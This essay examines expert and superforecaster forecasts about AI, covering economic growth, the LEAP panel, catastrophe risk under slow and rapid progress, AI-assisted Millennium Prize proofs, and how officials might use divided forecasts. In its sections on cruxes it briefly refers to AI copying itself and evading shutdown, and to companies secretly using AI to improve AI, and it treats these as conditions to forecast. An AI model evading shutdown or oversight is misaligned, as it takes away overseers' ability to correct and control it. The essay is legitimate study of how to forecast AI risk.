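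Economists disagree about how fast AI will improve. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But they expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030, so raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% should raise a growth forecast by 0.13 points. If they all expected rapid progress to bring growth of 30%, the same difference in probability would separate their forecasts by almost four points. The finding therefore holds only for people who think, as most of these economists do, that even very capable AI would change growth modestly.

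Karger and colleagues asked for ranges only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, so they had to infer a combined distribution for slow and moderate progress. They dropped experts whose answers implied a negative variance. Combining the two scenarios counts disagreement about which one will happen as disagreement about economics, but this probably matters little. Economists' median growth forecasts were 2.0% for slow progress and 2.6% for moderate, and the quartiles for the chance of slow progress were 16.8% and 60%. The difference between those quartiles would explain a gap of about 0.26 points in growth forecasts, while the quartiles of the growth forecasts within each scenario were 0.7 to 1.6 points apart.

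A more serious problem is that two economists can disagree about growth within a scenario for reasons unrelated to AI, such as immigration. About two-thirds of the within-scenario disagreement about 2030 growth comes from the slow and moderate scenarios. AI's effects seem to add to the disagreement, because the quartiles were furthest apart under rapid progress. But a cleaner test would subtract each economist's slow-progress forecast from their rapid-progress forecast, then look at how much the differences vary.

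Respondents may also have pictured different AI from the same scenario. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small, because people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, which range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's conclusion that the disagreement "is about the AI, not about the economics". By economics, Cunningham means questions such as how quickly people will adopt AI and how well it can substitute for human services.

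The extreme estimates support this view. The lowest comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who assumes that AI will take over 4.6% of work tasks within ten years. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume that AI will be able to do all work tasks within 20 years, and get growth of about 18% a year. But the estimates in between are harder to explain this way. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence and got 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times his result. Even the 4.6% depends partly on economics, because it is the share of tasks that AI could affect (20%) multiplied by the share of those that firms would find profitable to automate (23%).

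A model's result also isn't necessarily its authors' forecast. The 30-point estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, doesn't expect growth that fast in the next ten years. The two sides are therefore largely explaining different disagreements. Cunningham is probably right that assumptions about AI separate the models with the highest growth estimates from those with the lowest, while Karger and colleagues have good evidence that such assumptions don't explain much of the disagreement among ordinary economists.

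A second sample gave a similar result. In February 2026, LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey, included a shorter version of the same questions. Economists' median probability of rapid progress was 20%, twice the median in the main study, but the median overall forecast for growth by 2030 was again 2.5%.

### Policy preferences

Karger and colleagues also asked whether the United States should adopt six policies. The table gives support for four of them:

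| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| A guaranteed federal job | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

Differences in forecasts don't explain why economists and the public disagree so much about guaranteed jobs. The two groups made similar forecasts of growth and participation, and the economists thought a job guarantee would raise participation more than any of the other policies. The economists may object to its cost or doubt the value of the jobs. More accurate forecasts of AI's effects therefore might not bring the two groups closer on policy.

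The survey question about support didn't specify a scenario, so we can't tell from the answers whether economists would back a job guarantee if AI progress turned out to be rapid. Asking about support under each scenario would have been easy, and the answers would probably have been more useful to a government making contingency plans.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts completed at least one of LEAP's first three surveys in 2025: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Members answer five or six questions roughly once a month. Experts receive $2,000 a year, and there are prizes for accuracy and good explanations.

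The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, so LEAP's answers are quicker judgments than those in the eight-hour study. People with ties to effective altruism were more likely to join, making up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues found that correcting for this barely changed the results.

On average, individual uncertainty and disagreement contributed about equally to the variation in LEAP's forecasts, but the balance differed by question and date. For the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist, individual uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variation in forecasts for 2025 and 53% for 2030, so disagreement accounted for a larger share for the later year.

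Even so, disagreement usually accounted for a much larger share of the variance in LEAP than in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030, where it accounted for only about 16%. One likely reason is that economists can all start from the same long record of growth. There is no such record for questions like what share of new drug sales will come from drugs discovered with AI. A quarter of LEAP's experts put this share at 50% or more in 2040, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

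### A share of panelists or a probability?

LEAP's first survey also used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the state of AI. The average prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues originally reported as "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely resemble that scenario.

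In November 2025, a reader commenting on the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, objected that these are different quantities. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 80% of colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 15%, or 28%. A panelist who gives rapid progress a 90% chance and expects the same behaviour from colleagues should answer 73.5%. The two answers would match the panelists' own probabilities only if they expected everyone to choose correctly. In this example, the answers differ by 45.5 percentage points while the probabilities differ by 70, so the answers understate the disagreement.

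The institute's researchers replied that they need a question they can score. In 2030 people may still disagree about which scenario happened, but the institute can count the panel's votes and reward accurate predictions. They also argued that asking about colleagues is useful when a respondent is stubborn, because it separates that person's opinion from the group's likely verdict. They pointed out that the objection didn't affect the report's main findings, which were based on many other questions.

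By early December 2025 the institute had corrected both the paper and the announcement. *Introducing LEAP* now gives the 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose "rapid". This description is accurate, but it doesn't provide the experts' own probabilities. At least one respondent misread the question and gave a probability, and others may have done the same. A better survey would also ask for each person's own probability, without scoring it.

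The scenarios also drew criticism. The same reader thought that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, while some respondents believed AI had already reached the level it describes. People who disagree this much about current AI may mean quite different things by the same answer.

The economic study asked a better question, but respondents still gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match. The economists' 61.4% therefore includes any doubts they had about the panel's judgment. This probably doesn't change the finding about disagreement. If every economist expected the panel to misclassify 10% of rapid futures as something else and 10% of other futures as rapid, the differences between their answers would be 80% of the differences between their real beliefs. Correcting for this would raise scenario disagreement's contribution to the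 variance in 2030 growth from 0.3% to only about 0.5%.

### Risk forecasts under slow and rapid progress

A forecast that assumes a scenario avoids much of this problem, because the respondent doesn't have to say how likely the scenario is. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked about AI-related catastrophes that would kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

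| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes this difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but it is more than twelvefold by 2030. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of a catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

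Experts also expected rapid progress to increase less extreme harms. Their median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was $70 billion with rapid progress and $46 billion with slow progress. With rapid progress, they put the chance that at least four of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040, up from two now, at roughly 25%.

In one question that did not depend on a scenario, respondents estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. The next survey covered benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters thought life expectancy could rise by ten years if AI progress is rapid.

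Disagreement about the speed of progress doesn't seem enough to explain the dispute over catastrophe. If someone held the median expert's conditional forecasts, switching from certainty of slow progress to certainty of rapid progress would raise their catastrophe estimate for 2100 by only eight percentage points. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the two camps ended about 20 percentage points apart on an even worse outcome.

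The written reasons suggest that optimists and pessimists also disagreed about whether governments would act in time. Both groups agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but some people expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose safeguards before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

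## What happens when the questions resolve

When experts make a conditional forecast about AI, they also predict how their own opinions will change. Alice, for example, would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 28% if AI evaded shutdown by 2030 and at about 16% if it didn't. After the deadline, researchers can ask her again and check whether her answer matches her prediction.

### What a fair test needs

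A fair test needs conditional forecasts that people recorded before the event, a clear resolution, and new forecasts from the same people afterwards.

Ana, for example, expected to raise her forecast for the shared car from 70% to 90% if the mechanic found no rust, and Ben expected to go from 20% to 25%. Suppose the mechanic finds no rust, and the next day Ana says 75% and Ben says 24%. Ana moved only a quarter as far as she predicted, so rust was a weaker crux for her than she thought.

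The gap between them has still grown, from 50 points to 51, but this doesn't count against the method. Their own numbers implied a gap of 65 points after this answer. A list of cruxes passes the test if people move as they predicted, whether or not they move closer together.

Other news makes the test harder. If the mechanic also mentioned new brakes or a leaking radiator, Ana's 75% may reflect that too. Organisers should therefore ask again soon after the resolution and find out what else changed people's minds. They should collect the new number before reminding anyone of the old one, because people like to appear consistent.

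One person's answer to one question proves little. With dozens of people and questions, organisers could compare how much people predicted they would change their views with how much they did. If people typically changed their views half as much as they had predicted, readers would know to discount future crux scores.

### The 2022 forecasts, scored in 2025

The 2022 tournament on existential risk provides part of such a test. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, researchers scored the forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of these were about AI benchmarks, and both groups had underestimated AI's progress on all four. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability that each group had given to what happened:

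| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

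The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. This is a real advantage, but it doesn't count as four separate successes because all four outcomes depended on language models improving quickly. Anyone who underestimated that improvement was likely to give all four too low a probability.

Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, but the experts did worse on some climate technologies. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and these climate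 technologies, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend.

Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their long-term risk forecasts, which is the most important result for the dispute about AI risk. The researchers divided participants into four groups by accuracy, and the most accurate didn't consistently hold any particular view of the dangers by 2100. So a government can't use these scores to decide which camp to believe. Scoring participants only on the AI benchmark questions would be more relevant, but four related questions are too few to rank people reliably.

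This check shows who was surprised, but not whether they then updated their views on extinction as they had predicted. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* notes that participants did not keep updating their forecasts after the tournament.

Experts kept underestimating AI after the tournament. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them, so the jump was smaller than the percentages suggest, though the median expert had still expected it to take five years.

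### The Millennium Prize question

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Only one had been solved when LEAP asked about them, between 18 August and 15 September 2025. LEAP (2025) reports forecasts from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters of the probability that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert forecast for 2040 was 60%, with quartiles of 30% and 81%.

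Less than a year later, AI solved one. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September 2026, contains a proof, produced by an internal system, that the equations for fluid motion can break down. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's model. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

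Headlines such as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) don't count towards resolving the question "yes". The rule that Murphy and colleagues published requires "credible reports by CMI", the Clay institute, that AI has found a solution or that people who found one testify to substantial help from AI. Five specialists must also judge whether the AI's part was original and important, and whether anyone was likely to have produced it without AI.

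On a loose reading, the Clay Mathematics Institute may already have made the necessary report. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the announcement of the Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance". It also says that the institute still wants mathematicians to understand the proof and will not rush its evaluation.

On a strict reading, the institute has to accept the solution under its prize rules. The superforecaster Dan Mayland, who also worked on LEAP, reads the question this way in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He lists the conditions: publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Even a solution published in September 2026 could not be accepted before September 2028, so the 2027 question would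 resolve "no" although AI solved two of the problems in 2026. A "yes" by 2030 is possible, but the only earlier solution, to the Poincaré conjecture, was accepted after seven years. A "yes" by 2040 now looks very likely on either reading.

The part about AI's help should be easier to settle. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), so the five specialists can still discuss how much Claude contributed. For Navier–Stokes, there is little doubt about the AI's contribution.

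Slightly different wording would give a different answer. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires that an AI work independently and that its proof appear in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. In June 2026, the median forecast was December 2035. Alpöge's proof wouldn't yet qualify, because a person guided the search and the result came out as code.

### What the proofs say about the camps

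If the 2040 question resolves "yes", experts who said 81% will have done better than those who said 30%. Someone who had trusted both views equally should then favour the higher one by 81 to 30, or 2.7 to 1. This evidence is useful but far from decisive, because events with a 30% chance happen quite often. LEAP's quartiles also aren't camps, so the result wouldn't vindicate any shared view of how the world works.

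The speed of the result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasts combine two beliefs, one about how soon AI could find a proof and one about how soon the Clay institute would accept it. Both groups thought a "yes" by 2030 was unlikely, with a median forecast of 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. Mayland gave 2% for 2027 almost entirely because of the two-year rule. Under that rule, even someone who expected a proof in 2026 could reasonably have given 2%. Mayland suspected that the fine print had also lowered other people's forecasts for 2030.

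Mayland's forecast for 2030 was 40%, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. The timing was nearly right, although OpenAI solved one first. It would have been better to ask separately when AI would produce a computer-checked proof and when the Clay institute would accept one. The first question would have shown much more clearly who had underestimated AI.

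The proofs also can't settle the disagreement about extinction. Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same forecast for 2030, so they can't expect the outcome to bring them closer. The LEAP survey included no question about how an AI solution would change anyone's estimate of the danger, so there is no prediction to compare with current estimates.

### How the panel changed by 2026

LEAP does ask the same people again. From 20 April to 11 May 2026 it repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. The answers use a scale on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in June:

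| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Average expected level, summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 |
| Average expected level, spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
| Median year for AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |
| Median year for 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 |

The first two rows cover the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts', and the gap between the groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

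There are no earlier figures to compare with the years in the table, even though the institute presented the results as an update to AI timelines. Superforecasters underestimated AI more than experts did in the 2022 tournament, but they now expect these two milestones slightly sooner than experts do.

No panelist had recorded which events would make them raise their estimate of AI's impact. Without these conditional forecasts, the change can't confirm or refute any list of cruxes. It also came before either Millennium Prize proof. Repeating the question now would show how the panel responded to the proofs, though a lot of other news since May may also have affected the answers.

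Some of the new forecasts were out of date almost immediately. Respondents forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a skilled person. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

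### Waiting for the earlier cruxes

The 2023 adversarial collaboration has the conditional forecasts that LEAP lacks, but its top cruxes run until 2030. They can resolve "yes" early, for instance if METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, but they can't resolve "no" before the deadline. The complete test will also need new forecasts from the same 22 people.

A "no" mostly arrives gradually, so it would be a mistake to compare their forecasts just before and just after the deadline. Alice starts with a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will evade shutdown by 2030. Suppose that by the middle of 2030 nothing has happened and she has cut the 35% to 5%. Her forecast of catastrophe should already be down to 16.3%, and the final "no" will lower it only to 15.7%. The crux would have moved her forecast exactly as she predicted, but most of the change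 would have come before the deadline.

Comparing forecasts made in 2030 with those made in 2023 avoids this problem, but the later forecasts would also reflect seven years of other news, including the answers to the other cruxes. It would be better to ask participants every year for the chance of the crux and the chance of catastrophe, and see whether the two change together.

The conditional trees will take even longer. In August 2024 the institute posted questions from the project by McCaslin and colleagues on the forecasting website Metaculus. They include the ultimate question, whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, and four nearer-term questions, each with a pair of conditional forecasts. On the superforecasters' original tree, two of the four events had deadlines in 2030 and two in 2050. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so a change in its community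 forecast after a resolution could just mean that different people have joined. To test updating, researchers would have to follow individual users who forecast both before and after the resolution.

Organisers don't need to wait until 2030 to start. They could collect conditional forecasts about events due within a few months, ask the same people again afterwards, and repeat this many times. This could also help with AI forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but it puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges.

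### Why an answer may not bring camps together

An event may barely change people's forecasts if they already expected it. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem at 81%. If AI solves one, this person's catastrophe forecast rises only to 22%, whereas a failure would have lowered it to 11.5%. In the 2023 collaboration, both camps already gave AI about a 90% chance of outperforming people at most thinking tasks by 2100, so another success of that kind may not surprise either of them much.

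In other cases, the official answer depends on something other than what people care about. LEAP's question about AGI resolves when more than half of its panelists agree that AGI exists. If it resolves "yes", a panelist who disagreed could see no reason to change a forecast that depended on AGI really existing. Under the strict reading of the Millennium Prize question, a "no" for 2027 shouldn't reassure anyone worried about what AI could do.

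People can also accept the answer to one crux and base their view on another. Mayland mentions Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines can be good at things people find hard, such as complex calculations, and bad at things people find easy, such as moving objects around. A skeptic could accept that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis and still doubt that it can run a factory. Earlier records help to show whether this is an excuse. In 2023 the skeptics had already named weak physical abilities and slow deployment as reasons to expect a long delay, so a skeptic who raises them now isn't inventing a new objection. Someone who had written that such a proof would double their estimate, and who then left it unchanged, would have more to explain.

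## Whether decision-makers can use these outputs

Keith complained that climate economists wrote for a benevolent world dictator. He was asking who an analysis is for and what that reader needs. Both questions also apply to a report on AI risk, because a format that helps one reader can be useless to another.

### Four readers of one report

Suppose a report gives the final medians from the 2023 adversarial collaboration, 20% for the concerned camp and 0.12% for the skeptics. An analyst doing a cost-benefit study needs a single number for a formula, so two medians are hard to use. A minister deciding whether to require safety tests mainly needs to know whether the disagreement affects the choice. If both camps' forecasts justify the tests, the minister doesn't need to resolve the disagreement.

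Delegations negotiating a treaty on AI bring their own advisers, so a pooled forecast from one country's panel probably won't persuade the others. Separate forecasts from each camp of experts are more useful, because a diplomat can guess which camp another country's advisers belong to and look for terms that both camps would accept.

Research funders probably gain the most from seeing the disagreement. A minister has to settle on one policy, but a funder can support studies that interest either camp without deciding which is right. The disagreement also helps the funder choose studies. If every expert says 10%, they may all lack the same information. If half say 20% and half say almost zero, at least one side is badly wrong, and a study aimed at a crux might show which.

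The clearest public example of this work influencing a decision is a call for better AI benchmarks from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which the Forecasting Research Institute says its 2022 tournament helped inspire. Forecasters had expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks wasn't a crux in the dispute about AI's impact. The foundation had also funded some of the institute's research, so it was an unusually receptive audience.

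### One precaution at several prices

A precaution that would remove a danger completely is worth buying if the probability of the disaster is higher than the precaution's cost divided by the loss it prevents. If it costs a twentieth of the loss, the threshold is 5%. If it costs one two-thousandth, the threshold is 0.05%. Here is the advice that each camp's median and each pooled figure would give:

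| Threshold | Concerned camp (20%) | Skeptical camp (0.12%) | Arithmetic mean (10.1%) | Geometric mean of odds (1.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Buy | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| 1% | Buy | Don't buy | Buy | Buy |
| 5% | Buy | Don't buy | Buy | Don't buy |
| 15% | Buy | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |
| 30% | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |

At 0.05% and at 30%, reporting the camps separately doesn't change the decision. It can still save officials a lot of time, because they can see that they don't have to work out which camp is right about AI.

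At a threshold of 5%, the two camps' estimates lead to opposite decisions, and so do the two pooled figures. An official who receives only "10%" will buy the precaution, and one who receives only "1.7%" will not. Neither can tell that the decision depended on an analyst's choice of formula. An official who receives the two medians can see that it depends on how much weight each camp deserves. Using an ordinary weighted average, the precaution is worth buying if the concerned camp deserves a weight of more than about 25%. At a threshold of 1%, a weight of 4.4% is enough, so an official would have to be almost sure the skeptics were right before refusing the precaution.

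Real precautions rarely remove the whole danger. If this one removed only a tenth of it, each threshold would be ten times as high, so the 0.05% threshold would become 0.5% and the camps would no longer agree. They might also disagree about how well the precaution works, so a useful report would include each camp's forecasts of the risk with and without it. The Forecasting Research Institute finds that such conditional forecasts of a policy's effects often help decision-makers most.

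People who agree on the forecasts may still use different thresholds. For example, economists and the public made similar forecasts about growth and employment but disagreed sharply about guaranteeing everyone a job.

A government can sometimes avoid the dispute by splitting a policy into parts. Skeptics who would reject an expensive package may accept its cheapest measures. For example, the two camps behind the 2025 joint statement agreed that governments should watch for companies secretly using AI to improve AI.

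The timing of the danger matters too. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, discusses the similar chances (40% and 30%) that the two 2023 camps gave to a bad outcome from AI within a thousand years. She suggests that both camps have reason to take many of the same precautions, though one sees less urgency. Her suggestion makes sense for slow work such as building institutions. But the two totals covered different mixes of harms, so a law against misusing AI might satisfy many skeptics and do little about the concerned camp's main fear.

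### Conflicting advisers and vague ones

An official who dislikes seeing two camps could ask the experts to agree on a range instead. *Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reports three studies in which people received either conflicting messages from two equally believable sources or vague messages on which the sources agreed. Although both versions carried equivalent information, people generally preferred the vague agreement and considered conflicting sources less credible.

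The preference against conflicting sources was strong when the outcome was good, but people split almost evenly when it was bad. When a bad outcome was very likely, they tended to prefer conflicting sources, perhaps because one of them offered some hope. Catastrophes are bad outcomes, so readers of reports about them may not mind the conflict much.

Insurers are closer to real decision-makers, since they price risks for a living. *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) reports a study in which 80 American insurance professionals imagined covering 1,000 homes against a disaster that would cost $100,000 per damaged home. Two modelling firms estimated the yearly probability of damage. Each insurer priced cover for three hazards, each randomly paired with a different kind of advice. The table gives the geometric mean premium for one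 year's cover, excluding administrative costs. Geometric means limit the influence of a few very high answers.

| Hazard | Both firms say 1% | Both firms say 0.5% to 2% | One firm says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| House fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Insurers charged about 25% more for the agreed range than for the precise 1%, and about 30% more when the firms conflicted. The 4.5% difference between the range and the conflict could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.45). Conflict raised the price for floods and hurricanes, but not significantly, and significantly lowered it for fires. These results don't support Cabantous and colleagues' prediction that conflict would cost more.

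Part of the increase over the 1% case may also come from averaging. An insurer who averaged 0.5% and 2% would get 1.25% and expect to pay out $1,250 per home, 25% more than the $1,000 expected at 1%. Cabantous and colleagues checked for this, but they subtracted an expected loss of $1,125 instead of $1,250. With the correct figure, the average margin above the expected loss is $632 when the firms agree on 1%, $857 for the range and $823 for the conflict. So insurers probably did charge extra for uncertainty, but less than the study reports.

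Conflict did more damage to the firms' reputations, at least for fires. All the insurers thought both firms competent when they agreed on 1%, but only 60% did when the firms conflicted. For floods, the share fell from 88% to 76%, which could be chance. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires and seem to expect competent modellers to agree about them. For hurricanes, 52% found something unusual about the estimates when both firms gave exactly 1%, compared with 46% when the firms disagreed. Forecasting AI risk is much more like forecasting hurricanes than house fires, so officials who know the field may be more suspicious of close agreement than of a dispute.

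A ministry that receives only a report by camp may use it perfectly well, even if it would have picked a consensus report when offered both. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* tested this with choices about money in a 2025 experiment. When participants chose between a small certain payment and a larger uncertain one, it made no difference whether the uncertainty came from conflicting sources or from an agreed range. But when they had to choose directly between two lotteries that differed only in this respect, they overwhelmingly avoided the one with conflicting sources.

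One drawback of an agreed range is that people tend to read it as its midpoint. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* (Smithson, 2015) reanalysed answers from people in 24 countries who had read sentences from climate reports containing words such as "likely". The participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each sentence was meant to convey. About 75% of the best estimates were within five percentage points of the midpoint between the lowest and highest. A reader who treats "between 0.12% and 20%" the same way will take it to mean about 10%, which is again the arithmetic mean.

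These experiments are only a rough guide to how officials would read a report on AI. The insurers saw two estimates that differed by a factor of four, while the AI camps' medians differ by a factor of about 167. Each camp's distribution is also vague, and in 2015 Smithson knew of no study of how people combine estimates that are both vague and conflicting.

### What disagreement does to public trust

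Governments also worry that publishing a dispute will make people distrust the experts. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, collected 68 experiments from 48 publications, with 38,947 participants. Of the four kinds of uncertainty they distinguished, disagreement among scientists had negative effects most often, in 17 of the publications. They write that it never had a positive effect, although their table seems to list an exception, in a study of electromagnetic fields.

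In seven of those 17 publications, the only main effect listed as negative in the table is that readers thought scientists were less certain, or felt less certain themselves. If scientists really do disagree, an honest report should have this effect.

The average effects on trust are small. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined 71 studies with 62,895 participants. They measured effects in standard deviations:

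| Effect of showing disagreement | Size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the subject seems | 0.41 | 0.26 to 0.56 |
| Credibility | −0.08 | −0.19 to 0.02 |
| Attitudes toward the subject | −0.12 | −0.25 to 0.00 |
| Intention to act | −0.12 | −0.24 to 0.00 |

An effect of −0.12 would put the average reader who saw the disagreement at about the 45th percentile of those who didn't. Readers clearly noticed the dispute, but it barely changed how much they believed the source.

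Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about uncertainty in general in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*. They found no overall effect on trust across 28 studies, 23 of which had null results. Disagreement can increase trust in some settings. In work by Jensen and colleagues, described in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, people expressed more trust in the medical profession when outside researchers pointed out a study's uncertainties than when its own authors did.

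Average effects can hide opposite reactions. Gustafson and Rice describe an experiment by Nan and Daily in which reading about a scientific dispute over vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents more opposed. In another experiment, Aklin and Urpelainen told people that 60%, 80% or 98% of experts agreed about an environmental policy. Stronger agreement raised support among people who trusted scientists and lowered it among people who didn't, possibly because they suspected collusion. Hiding a dispute among experts may therefore backfire with the people whose trust a government most wants to win.

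Most of this research is about the public. In the studies that Guo and colleagues combined, 39% of the samples were students. The research gives some reassurance about publishing disagreement, but it can't show how a minister with a budget and a political position would respond to it.

### What governments have received so far

The International AI Safety Report is the most prominent attempt to summarise expert opinion on AI for governments. Countries at the 2023 Bletchley AI Safety Summit commissioned the series. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to the advisory panel for *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed, and they had full control over the content.

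The first edition, in January 2025, described disagreement in words. It reported that some experts considered it implausible that people might lose control of AI, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. A minister could learn from this that there were at least three positions, but not whether each group's estimate was above or below a given threshold, because "modest" could mean 0.1% or 10%. The minister also couldn't tell what evidence would change each group's view.

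The 2026 edition takes a similar approach to the pace of progress. In a passage that Computer Weekly quotes, it lists a plateau, a slowdown, steady improvement and dramatic acceleration as possibilities, and gives reasons why progress might slow. It also notes disagreement about how much AI will affect jobs. Governments can use this list of possibilities to check whether their plans would work in each case, but they would need probabilities to decide how much to spend preparing for each.

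The experts may have good reasons for avoiding numbers, since their text has to be acceptable to many contributors and nominated advisers with very different views. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, on its page *International AI safety report 2026*, also points out that the report doesn't recommend specific policies. An annex could add numbers without forcing a consensus by giving each camp's forecasts under slow and rapid progress, as LEAP already does for experts as a whole. It could also include a short list of cruxes.

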